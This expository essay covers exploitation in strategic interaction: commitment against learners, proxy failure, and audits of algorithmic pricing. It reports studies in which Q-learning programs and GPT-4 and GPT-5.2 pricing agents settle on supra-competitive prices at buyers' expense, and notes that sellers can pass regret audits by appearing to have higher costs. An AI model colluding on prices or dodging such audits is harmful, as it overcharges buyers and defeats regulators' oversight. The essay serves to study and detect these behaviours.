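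Useful information can leave the party who receives it worse off. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player A compares the worst result that each move could bring. In one example, A would move right, which would give player B a payoff of 2. Before A moves, B reveals something that improves the worst result on the left, so A moves left and B gets 3. Suppose A had thought that left would bring A 1 or 4 and right would bring 2 or 5, and B truthfully reveals that the 1 can't happen. A then moves left and gets 4, which is a gain if right would have brought 2 but a loss if it would have brought 5.

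Once the test shows that a party relied on another's response, an investigator can compare how well the other party met its goal with how well it would have done if the first hadn't acted. The stallholder made a sale that might not have happened otherwise, whereas the marketplace put worse tools at the top of its list. The comparison has to be with the first party not acting at all, because a victim of blackmail may be better off paying than refusing but would have been better off still without the threat.

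Under this comparison, nearly every good move in chess counts as exploitation, because whatever helps one player hurts the other. The players have agreed to compete on those terms, so whether a particular trick is acceptable depends on the rules of the game.

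## What anticipation gains, and in which games

Suppose two producers sell the same good and have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. A producer whose rival produces *y* earns the most by producing half of 12 − *y*. If both choose at the same time, each produces 4, because 4 is the best reply to 4. The price is then 4 and each earns 16.

Now suppose one of them commits first, perhaps by building a plant that can run at only one rate. If it makes *x*, it expects its rival to make half of 12 − *x*, so it will earn *x*(12 − *x*)/2. Its earnings are highest when *x* is 6. The rival then makes 3, the price falls to 3, the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

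The payoffs are the same in both cases. The leader earns 2 more because it anticipates the rival's response and can bind itself in advance. If the rival had stayed at 4 whatever happened, making 6 would have earned the leader only 12, so the leader's choice passes the switch-off test for working through another's response. The leader has to bind itself because, once the rival makes 3, the leader would earn more by cutting its output to 4.5, and a rival who expected that cut would make more than 3.

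A party's leader's value is the most it can get by committing first, when the other party then responds as well as it can. Here that value is 18. Economists call it the Stackelberg value, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets where one firm commits first.

### Who pays for the leader's gain

The follower lost 7 in this example, but a follower can also gain. Suppose two shops sell similar goods and choose prices instead of quantities. The number of units each shop sells is 4, plus its rival's price, minus its own price. If they choose at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 16. If one commits first, it charges 6, the other responds with 5, and both earn more than 16.

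| | Leader earns | Follower earns | Buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, both choose at once | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Quantities, one commits first | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Prices, both choose at once | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Prices, one commits first | 18 | 25 | 6 or 5 |

The leader gains 2 in both markets. The rival loses and buyers benefit when the producers choose quantities, but the reverse happens when the shops choose prices. Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proves that under fairly general conditions, the follower in a symmetric pair of firms earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned if both had chosen at the same time.

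Committing first can also gain nothing. In the lottery contest for a prize of 100, a leader who spends *x* and anticipates its rival's best reply has an expected payoff of 10√*x* − *x*. This is highest at *x* = 25, the same amount each contestant spends when neither commits first.

### Committing against a learner

Few real rivals calculate a best reply, but many adjust to experience. A party's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, against the same moves by the other party. A no-regret learner follows a rule that shrinks its average regret per round towards zero, whatever the other party does. Several standard learning algorithms have this property.

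Suppose the leader holds its output at 6 and its rival is a no-regret learner. If the rival produces *y*, it earns *y*(6 − *y*), which equals 9 − (*y* − 3)². Its best output is therefore 3, and its average regret is the average squared distance between its output and 3. Once this regret falls to 0.01, the rival's average output is within 0.1 of 3, and the leader earns an average of at least 17.4 a round without needing to know which learning rule the rival uses.

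Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a party that plans ahead can get as close as it likes to its leader's value per round against any no-regret learner, apart from losses that become negligible over time. The result applies to two-party games with a finite number of actions. The planner commits to a strategy that makes the reply it wants strictly better for the learner than any other. Every other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can't choose those replies very often.

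The theorem assumes that the planner knows the learner's payoffs and that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. Without the second assumption, the learner might be indifferent between the reply the planner wants and another, and no commitment could make it strictly prefer the one the planner wants.

### Why zero-sum games are different

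In a zero-sum or constant-sum game, the leader's value equals the ordinary equilibrium value. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses the example of a penalty kick, which is matching pennies again, with the kicker winning 1 if the kicker and goalkeeper choose different sides. A kicker who announces a side loses every time, while one who commits to equal odds averages zero, the same as in equilibrium without commitment. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this result to every finite two-party constant-sum game.

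Deng and colleagues show that a planner facing a no-regret learner can't do better than this value per round in the long run. Whatever the kicker gains, the goalkeeper loses, so the goalkeeper's regret limits the kicker's gain. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis give the exact relation:

kicker's gain above the game's value = goalkeeper's regret − the cost of the kicker's lopsidedness

The last term is what the kicker would have lost to a goalkeeper who dived to the same side every time, whichever side was better overall. Suppose the goalkeeper's regret over 1,000 kicks is 60. If the kicker split the kicks evenly, the kicker ends up 60 above the game's value. If 60% of the kicks went left, a goalkeeper who always dived left would have won 200, so the kicker ends up 140 below the game's value.

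A small gain is still possible while the goalkeeper learns. With the best known methods, the total gain grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 kicks it is on the order of 100, or about 0.01 per kick, and the average gain keeps falling. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, find that similarly limited gains are available against the whole "follow the regularized leader" family of learning rules.

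A careless learner can lose much more. If the goalkeeper always dives to the side of the previous kick, the kicker can alternate sides and score every time. The goalkeeper's regret then grows by about 1 per kick, because always diving left would have broken even. A chess engine exploits the same kind of weakness when it steers a rival into openings that the rival plays badly.

"Adversarial" and "zero-sum" therefore mean different things. In a zero-sum game, a party gains almost nothing in the long run by modelling an opponent that learns competently. A party can gain by committing first against an opponent that responds well, but only if the game is not constant-sum, and even then it may gain nothing, as in the lottery contest. An investigator who looked for exploitation only where interests are fully opposed would miss the producer that committed to 6.

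### Getting more than the leader's value

Against some learners, a planner can do better than any fixed commitment by changing its behaviour partway through. Deng and colleagues show this with a small game in which the planner picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell gives the planner's payoff, then the learner's. The 0.01 stands for a small bonus that the paper ties to the learner's precision.

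| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner's leader value is 0. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the planner loses 2 a round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average.

Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the column that would have earned the most in total so far. The planner plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, whose total climbs to 5, while Middle's falls to −500 and Right's stays at 0. The planner has earned nothing so far and then switches to Bottom. After five rounds, Left's total is back to 0 and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but making up its deficit takes the rest of the game. The planner earns 2 a round for about 495 rounds,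 or 990 in all.

The learner had no regret. It gained 5 on Left, lost 5 after the switch and earned nothing on Right, for a total of 0, and it could not have earned more by playing any single column for the whole game. Yet it would have earned 1 by playing Middle in each of the 495 rounds when it played Right. Regret is itself a metric, and the learner scored perfectly on it while missing almost half a point per round on average.

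Swap regret detects this failure by checking, for each action, whether some other action would have done better in the rounds when the learner used it. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a planner can't get more than its leader's value per round from a learner with no swap regret. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions, because having no regret then also means having no swap regret.

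The vulnerable rules are "mean-based", meaning they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well behind another's. They include multiplicative weights, one of the most common learning algorithms. According to *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025), a seller facing a no-regret buyer in an auction can sometimes take nearly all the value of the trade, far more than the seller could take from a fully strategic buyer. But Deng and colleagues note that other no-regret rules protect the buyer from this.

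The learner's loss in the example is harder to measure. If the planner had played Top throughout, which is an equilibrium when the learner plays Left, the learner would have earned 10 points and the planner none. The planner's manoeuvre therefore gained it 990 points and left the learner only 10 worse off. The 495 points the learner would have earned from Middle are a fair measure of its mistake, but if it had avoided the mistake, the planner would have had no reason to play Bottom for so long.

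### What the planner has to know

A planner that knows the game can find its leader's value efficiently, but finding the best sequence of moves is much harder. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get within a small fixed amount per round of the best sequence's payoff against a mean-based learner outside zero-sum games. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. In zero-sum games, a planner can easily come close to the best payoff, but it has little to gain from planning.

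The planner faces a bigger obstacle when it doesn't know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that are identical from the planner's side. Whatever method the planner uses, in one of these games some no-regret learner will keep the planner's payoff below its leader's value by a fixed amount per round. Steering becomes possible if the planner knows enough about how the learner updates. It can then use some rounds to estimate the learner's payoffs before committing to a strategy that leaves a margin for error.

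Even when anticipation works, it may take too long. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) describes games in which finding the leader's strategy against a certain mean-based learner takes exponentially many rounds in the number of actions. In the same games, finding it against a learner with no swap regret takes far fewer rounds. That learner is better protected but easier to lead, because it responds to recent changes before its whole history shifts.

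A planner can also fall short of its leader's value when it faces several learners. *Playing against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 whenever they choose matching options. The planner earns 1 if they match on one option and nothing if they match on the other. Its leader's value is 1, which optimistically assumes that the learners pick the option it prefers. But if they start on the other option, neither has a reason to switch, and the planner earns nothing. D'Andrea proves that if the learners meet a standard similar to no swap regret, the planner can still secure a lower value, which assumes the stable pattern of play among them that is worst for the planner.

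Because of these limits, a party can steer a rival only if it has some way to know how the rival would respond, such as access to the rival's payoffs, its update rule or a long record of its behaviour. An investigator can check whether the accused party had such a source.

Parties often have a reason to anticipate each other. Brown and colleagues study two-party games in which every equilibrium involves random choices and both parties use no-swap-regret learning. In almost all such games, at least one party would do significantly better by committing to its leader's strategy instead. Zero-sum games are among the exceptions.

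### The slower party leads

Parties that keep adjusting to each other have no set first mover. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the parties' relative update speeds determine who leads. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find messages that get past it, so the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers lead, because their results depend on how the filter reacts. The party with more data and faster computers may therefore be the follower.

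Zrnic and colleagues cite a report of ride-share drivers who took advantage of how quickly a platform raised fares when drivers were scarce. The drivers sometimes logged off together, waited for the price to jump and then came back.

Being slow is not enough to gain the leader's advantage. Suppose one producer changes its output once a year and its rival adjusts every week. If the slow producer replies to its rival's latest output, starting from 6, it moves to 4.5, then to about 4.1, and ends at 4. If it instead tries 4, 5, 6 and 7 for a year each, it earns profits of roughly 16, 17.5, 18 and 17.5. Comparing these leads it to choose 6 without forecasting its rival's behaviour, because each year's profit already includes the effect of the rival's response.

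Reversing the order can help both sides. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' models, a decision-maker predicts people's outcomes from data those people can exaggerate. In the model's simplest form, each applicant has a true quality, which has mean 0 and variance 1 across the population. Applicants can inflate their reported quality by any amount *m* up to 2. The decision-maker multiplies the report by a weight *w*, so applicants gain *wm*. The decision-maker's loss, beyond unavoidable error, is half of (1 − *w*)² + *w*²*m*².

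Applicants game the metric less when they lead, because they anticipate the decision-maker's response. If the decision-maker leads, applicants exaggerate by the full 2 at any positive weight. The decision-maker's best weight is then 1/5, its extra loss is 0.40 and applicants gain 0.4. If applicants lead, they know that exaggerating by *m* will lead the decision-maker to set a weight of 1/(1 + *m*²). Exaggerating by 2 would reduce the weight to 1/5, so they stop at 1. The weight is then 1/2, the extra loss falls to 0.25 and applicants gain 0.5.

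This result depends on treating the applicants as one party. Each of a thousand separate applicants would have almost no effect on the weight and would still exaggerate by 2, so both sides would be back at 0.4. To do better, the applicants would have to coordinate, as the drivers did. The decision-maker could also cancel an exaggeration that is the same for everyone by subtracting a constant from every report, but the model doesn't allow this. Zrnic and colleagues find the same preference for letting applicants lead in a second model, where only people who should get a negative result can exaggerate, so a constant could not fully cancel the exaggeration.

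### Learners that come to cooperate

Anticipation can also get two parties out of a bad equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learning programs usually end up defecting. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how a method called LOLA surprised researchers in 2018 by doing better. Each LOLA agent considered how its own moves would change the other agent's next update, and the agents arrived at tit-for-tat by themselves.

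*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) traces this cooperation to extortion. Extortion is the best strategy against a naive learner, which adapts without considering that the other party adapts too. The extorter rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile for the learner, and keeps more than an equal share of the benefit. When two extorters meet, each makes it profitable for the other to cooperate, so both cooperate more.

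In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this in three steps. Their agents played 100-round games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. First, an agent trained against many simple fixed opponents learned to work out whom it was facing and adapt during the game. The researchers then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative.

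Agents also learned to cooperate when the researchers combined these steps and had each agent play half its games against another learner and half against fixed opponents. When the researchers told the agents whom they were facing, or removed the fixed opponents, the agents ended in mutual defection. So they seem to have needed practice at inferring an opponent's behaviour. The final step was less reliable with a more standard training method, because some pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first but later fell back into defection.

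Understanding the other party doesn't always lead to cooperation. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents that gave little weight to their partner's welfare mostly refused to cooperate even after learning that the partner was cooperative. An accurate model of a generous partner can also help an agent exploit that partner.

Most of this evidence comes from two-party games, where each party can tell who defected and respond to that party alone. For this reason, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), which trains agents to predict how the other player will respond to their actions, studies only two-player games. In a larger group, withholding cooperation may punish parties that did nothing wrong.

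Cooperation between the parties can also harm someone else. If the two producers learned to restrain each other, each could produce 3 and earn 18, as much as the lone leader did. Buyers would then pay a price of 6, twice what they paid when one producer led and the other followed.

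## Testing behaviour that was learned, not planned

Two producers may keep each other's output low because they struck a deal, or because each reasoned that the other would retaliate if it made more. Two programs might also reach this result without anyone planning it, by trying outputs at random for months and keeping whatever earned the most.

Learned behaviour is a problem for the switch-off test, which asks whether a party would act the same way if the other stopped responding. A shopkeeper who hears that a rival has stopped watching prices can reconsider her own, but a program that has finished training carries on as before because its behaviour comes from past experience. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention has the same weakness, since it assumes an agent that adapts optimally to changes. A more useful question is whether the program would have learned the behaviour if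 the other party had never responded.

### Selection without a schemer

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that proxy failure needs neither intention nor awareness. They describe a regulator that rewards or selects agents by a proxy, where an agent can be anything this feedback affects. The Hanoi residents who bred rats in 1902 to collect a French bounty on tails knew what they were doing, as did the cobra breeders in the story. In addiction, by contrast, the agents are patterns of brain activity that compete for reinforcement, and dopamine is the proxy for value. A drug that directly raises dopamine strengthens the patterns that lead to taking it, even though those patterns cannot plan.

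The failure requires only feedback on the proxy and some way to raise the proxy without serving the goal. Such shortcuts often take less effort than serving the goal, so even random variation will produce them sooner or later. John and colleagues describe this as a pressure that other forces can counteract. For example, some animal signals stay honest because the animal can't fake them.

A commentary published with the article describes a further stage in academia, where players worsen one another's proxy failures and outsiders exploit the proxies that academics pursue. A publisher that charges fees to researchers who need longer lists of papers would be one such outsider. It may have planned to profit from that need, or it may have launched twenty journals and kept the three that made money. Either way, its income depends on researchers chasing a publication count. Selection can therefore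 lead a party to exploit another's metric even if the party never modelled it.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled this kind of selection in *The natural selection of bad science*. Their simulated laboratories compete to publish, and the successful ones pass their methods on to new laboratories with small variations. Rewarding publication lowers the quality of research and increases the share of false findings, whatever the researchers intend.

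Suppose two laboratories each test 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and publish only positive results. Both detect 8 of the 10. The careful laboratory wrongly confirms 5% of the 90 false hypotheses, so it publishes 12.5 papers on average, of which 36% are wrong. The careless one wrongly confirms 20%, so it publishes 26 papers on average, of which 69% are wrong. If new laboratories copy whoever publishes most, careless methods spread, even if both directors believe in their methods.

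If funders stopped counting papers, neither laboratory would change what it does, so the switch-off test would show no exploitation. But careless methods would stop spreading, because their only advantage was a higher paper count. To see this, an investigator has to look at how the population of laboratories changes, not only at individual laboratories.

The model has held up fairly well. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes an independent attempt to rebuild it. In a 2023 correction, Smaldino and McElreath reported a coding error that had stopped a laboratory's replication rate from affecting its success, but said their conclusions still held. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* points out a more important issue, the model's assumption that laboratories rarely or never publish negative results. In the example above, if both laboratories published everything,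 each would have 100 papers and the careless one would have no advantage.

### Why collusion is hard to place

Pricing programs are the best-studied test bed for learned behaviour, because researchers can freeze them, rerun them and swap their opponents. Two of the main experiments, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) and *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), use the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If each sets its best price given the other's, each charges 1.47 and earns 22.3 per period, on the scale used by Fish and colleagues. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 from each, and total sales would fall from about 94 units to 73.

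The sellers therefore have a positive-sum relation with each other, at the buyers' expense. Buyers look for the lowest price and rely on the sellers to undercut each other. When the sellers stop undercutting, the lowest price no longer indicates a good deal.

Neither seller exploits the other here, and it is doubtful that they exploit the buyers in the strict sense. Each seller can keep its price high because its rival doesn't undercut it. Comparing prices still helps the buyers, since the sellers would earn even more if buyers bought at random. Cooperation between the sellers is what harms the buyers, which supports Hammond and colleagues' decision to treat collusion as a separate category.

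*Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, independently learn strategies that take advantage of biases in AI shopping agents. The strategies would be useless if the agents ignored whatever triggers their biases, so this is exploitation even if nobody designed it.

### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues' programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with an entry for every combination of the two sellers' last prices and its own next price. With 15 possible prices, that made 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated one entry using the profit it had just earned and its estimate of future profit. It chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the best entry. Nobody designed the programs to cooperate, and they could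 not communicate.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, stopping a session when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods. The programs captured 70–90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned over ordinary competition. In the setting they studied most closely, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

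High prices alone don't establish that the programs had learned a strategy. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing undercutting. To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues froze both programs after training and forced one to cut its price for one period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. They then let both programs follow their learned rules again, and compared the profits of the program that had cut its price with what it would have earned without the cut.

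The rival responded with a cut of its own. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut was unprofitable, costing the program that made it 3–4% of its discounted profits on average.

The researchers also tested programs for which punishment should not work. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish rivals, and they made only modest extra profits. Short-sighted programs give little weight to the future profits that punishment would reduce. When a program valued the next period's profit at only 35% of the current period's, the gain fell from over 80% to 16%, much of which could have come from rounding prices to the nearest allowed level. The gain was slightly higher for even more short-sighted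 programs, which theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that changing how much a program values future profit also changes how well it learns.

To use this test, an investigator must be able to control one party's actions and watch the other's response. That response can be misleading, because the programs spent the end of training at a few familiar prices and their table entries for other prices may have been poor. Any disturbance might then make them drop to low prices and climb back. Calvano and colleagues mapped one session in which the programs did roughly this from every other pair of prices, even when both had moved away from the usual prices together.

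After a small forced price cut, both programs went below the forced price before recovering. A system drifting back to its resting point would have gone straight up, so this is evidence against a purely mechanical explanation. But the programs might still fall to low prices after any disturbance. Forcing a price rise would be a useful control. A seller that raises its price loses customers to its rival, so a rival that punishes only to deter undercutting has no reason to respond with a cut. If it cuts its price anyway, the response probably isn't a deterrent.

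### Changing the partner

Another test replaces one party with a fixed rule and lets the other keep learning. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and earn 32.7 each. The best price against a rival that always charges 1.80 is about 1.61, which earns 36.4. If the learning program lowers its price to about 1.61, the rival's responses had probably kept its price up. If it stays at 1.80 after plenty of practice, it is a poor learner.

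Retraining the program requires a working copy of it and a realistic simulation of the market. It can also take a long time, since Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting. Retraining also changes the program, so the investigator may end up studying a different program from the one that caused the complaint.

A quicker version of the test turns learning off and pairs each program with a new partner. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) did this with Q-learning programs from separate training runs and found that prices were high only when the two programs had trained together. A program's learned rule was useless with a new partner. The paper also reports five audits that looked for a punishment mechanism, and none found one. It concludes that training had produced a property of the pair, whereas deterrence would be a property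 of each program.

The re-matching is weaker evidence against punishment than it seems. Suppose one pair has settled on 1.70 and another on 1.85, and every program punishes any other price. If programs from different pairs are matched, each punishes the other's usual price by cutting its own. Programs that had learned to punish would therefore fail this test too, much as the two language models trained on different driving conventions failed to clear a path for an ambulance. The five audits of the mechanism itself are better evidence.

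The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market. In practice, this effect of re-matching means that a firm that trains its program privately may pose less risk than one whose program keeps learning alongside its competitors'.

### Strategy or poor learning?

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports a distinction between "genuine" collusion, which depends on reward and punishment, and "spurious" collusion, where programs have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. Buyers pay the same price in both cases, but better learning programs would end spurious collusion, while genuine collusion might persist.

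Several researchers think Q-learning's high prices are mostly spurious. Den Boer and colleagues examined the method in detail and concluded that the 2020 simulations "do not give sufficient evidence" that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin blame imperfect exploration. A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it has just tried. If it tries 1.60 during a price war, its estimate for that price will be low and will stay low until the program happens to try 1.60 again.

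Better learning seems to remove the problem in some settings. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Asker and colleagues traced the high prices to this habit of updating one entry at a time. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that collusion in auctions disappears if programs can also work out what their other bids would have earned. The 2025 survey reports that Q-learning programs that explore enough don't collude.

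*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that programs without memory can keep prices high for a very long time, though not forever, which is a problem for the view that high prices require punishment. The time until prices fall grows extremely fast with the programs' patience. Calvano and colleagues used memoryless programs as a control and found that they made little extra profit, so the result of that control seems to depend on the settings.

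*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) takes a position between the two sides. Programs that explore little tend to make the same choices at the same time. Each program's experience of cooperating then comes mostly from periods when its rival was cooperating too, so cooperation looks better than it is. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling" and count it as collusion, because the results look the same as those of sellers who punish one another but can't observe each other perfectly. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, programs would have to choose at random about 70% of the time to be sure of learning to defect, far more than is usual in practice.

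The doubters seem to be right about the origin of many of these high prices, since changes that only help a program learn can remove them. But Calvano and colleagues also calculated each trained program's best reply to its rival's frozen rule. In about half the sessions of their main experiment, both programs were playing that best reply, and on average they fell short of it by only 0.2%. So a clumsy learning process may still leave each seller facing a rival that makes undercutting unprofitable. An investigator should ask separately how the behaviour arose and whether either party could now gain by abandoning it.

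### Language models that set prices

The 2025 survey found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. Language models are easier to adopt because they need no long training period in the market. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each copy saw up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, and wrote itself notes for the next period. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a computer program.

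The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two prompts. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other added that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the second prompt, the average price was 1.69 and each seller earned 28.6. The first led to even higher prices and profits close to a monopoly's. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt in February 2026. The average price was 1.79 and each seller earned 27.2, which gave them about 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over the competitive level. The newer model's results were less extreme but still well above the competitive level.

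The researchers then tested whether the models' written plans affected prices. They reset sessions to an early period, replaced one model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set a price. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Each replacement also erased the model's other notes, but this can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The plans do influence behaviour, although the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between competitive and monopoly prices. Explicit mentions of price wars were also rare, appearing in 239 of 88,419 sentences.

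The models responded only weakly to each other's prices. With the first prompt, when a rival's price was 0.20 lower, a model's next price was about 0.02 lower on average, and roughly half of that reduction carried over to the following period. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.60 for one period, it gains about 3.7 in that period. If the rival responded only as much as this average, the first seller would later lose about 2.1, so the cut would still be profitable. The plans contained warnings of price wars, but the typical response was too mild to count as one. The average may hide sharper reactions to large cuts, and forcing a large cut in a reset session would show whether it does.

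If fear of later punishment were holding prices up, a seller that cared less about the future should charge less. In 12 sessions, Fish and colleagues told the models that earlier profit is always better than later profit, but the average price barely changed, from 1.69 to 1.68. The instruction may have backfired, because these models were more likely to express concern about price wars in their plans. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), however, finds that differences in patience between language-model sellers undermine collusion, since the less patient seller has more to gain from undercutting.

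### Measuring regret from records

Outside the laboratory, an investigator often can't borrow a firm's software or force the firm to cut its price, and has only records to work from. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that prices rose substantially after both stations in a two-station market switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. This is evidence that the problem isn't confined to simulations, but a rise in prices doesn't show whether the programs had learned to punish, failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, or done something else. Similarly, *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) reports that its simulated sellers passed on only part of a fall in costs, but rightly declines to treat this as proof of strategic collusion.

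Hartline and colleagues propose measuring a seller's swap regret from its own data, with its prices as the actions. Regret is low if the seller was already responding well to the market, and high if it kept its price up when undercutting would have been more profitable.

The seller must log each price, the resulting sales, and the probabilities with which its program chose among the possible prices. An auditor uses the probabilities to estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices. If the program charges 1.60 one time in ten, each sale at 1.60 counts ten times in the estimate for that price. The auditor then calculates the seller's regret for every plausible production cost and uses the lowest result. The seller passes if that figure is below a set limit.

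A test based on ordinary regret would miss some collusion. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. The second seller always charges 0.66. The first can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than any single price would have earned, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it does have swap regret.

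The original test works only if the program sometimes tries every possible price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement by assuming the worst about prices the program never tried. The paper also constructs a market in which one seller leads a mean-based learner into charging high prices. Both sellers profit, and neither has ordinary regret in the long run. But at least one must have swap regret, because two sellers can't both avoid it while charging more than the competitive price.

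A seller can still pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, a price of 1.80 from both sellers is far above the competitive level if their costs are 1, but it is the competitive price if their costs are about 1.38. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations, where Q-learning sellers failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely but passed when the range of plausible costs was too wide. The audit also needs a lot of data, so it suits busy online markets better than a pair of petrol stations.

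Failing the test is also ambiguous, because a program that optimizes badly has high regret even if it has never colluded. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing programs are easy to obtain. That is reasonable for a regulator setting a standard, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know whether a pair of programs learned to collude or just learned poorly.

A seller can also have regret while buyers benefit. The producer that committed to making 6 lowered the price, but a regret test would flag it because it could have earned more by cutting its output once its rival had responded.

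## How market law separates hard trading from manipulation

Officials who police financial and energy markets often have to decide whether a trader was simply pursuing profit or exploiting how others would respond. They can't forbid traders from anticipating one another, because every trader tries to predict prices, and prices depend on what other traders do. They also need evidence that will stand up in court, sometimes about orders that lasted less than a second.

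### Orders placed to be cancelled

Traders on an exchange can see one another's unfilled orders. A large volume of buy orders suggests strong demand, so many trading programs use the balance of buy and sell orders as a metric of where the price is heading. A spoofer moves this metric without changing real demand by placing large orders and canceling them before anyone can accept them.

In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) gives the example of a trader who wants to buy corn futures (contracts for later delivery) at $3.00 a bushel when the price is $3.05. The trader places a small order to buy at $3.00 and large orders to sell at $3.04, then $3.03 and so on. Other traders see an apparent glut and lower their prices. Once someone sells at $3.00, the trader cancels the large orders, and can then do the same in reverse to sell the contracts at $3.10.

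The US Congress banned spoofing in 2010 and defined it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". This definition covers only what traders plan to do with their own orders. Prosecutors don't have to show that the trader manipulated the market, which makes spoofing easier to prove than exploitation in general.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets, and its *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how it would apply the ban on spoofing. Recklessness is not enough for a violation, and a trader may cancel an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. But a single order can violate the ban, and a partial fill doesn't automatically clear the trader. The CFTC's four examples are orders that create false market depth, create artificial price movements, overload an exchange's quotation system, or delay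 other people's trades. The last two needn't mislead anyone about demand, so the legal category is wider than Manheim's input spoofing.

### Coscia's decoys

For about ten weeks in 2011, the commodities trader Michael Coscia used two programs to spoof futures markets, earning $1.4 million. In one round, he offered to sell five copper contracts at 32755, above the market price, and placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. After selling the five contracts, he placed an order to buy five at 32750 and large orders to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. The price dropped, he bought the five contracts, and the program cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned him the smallest possible price step on five contracts.

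A jury convicted him, and Ripple's court upheld the conviction. Part of the evidence was statistical:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
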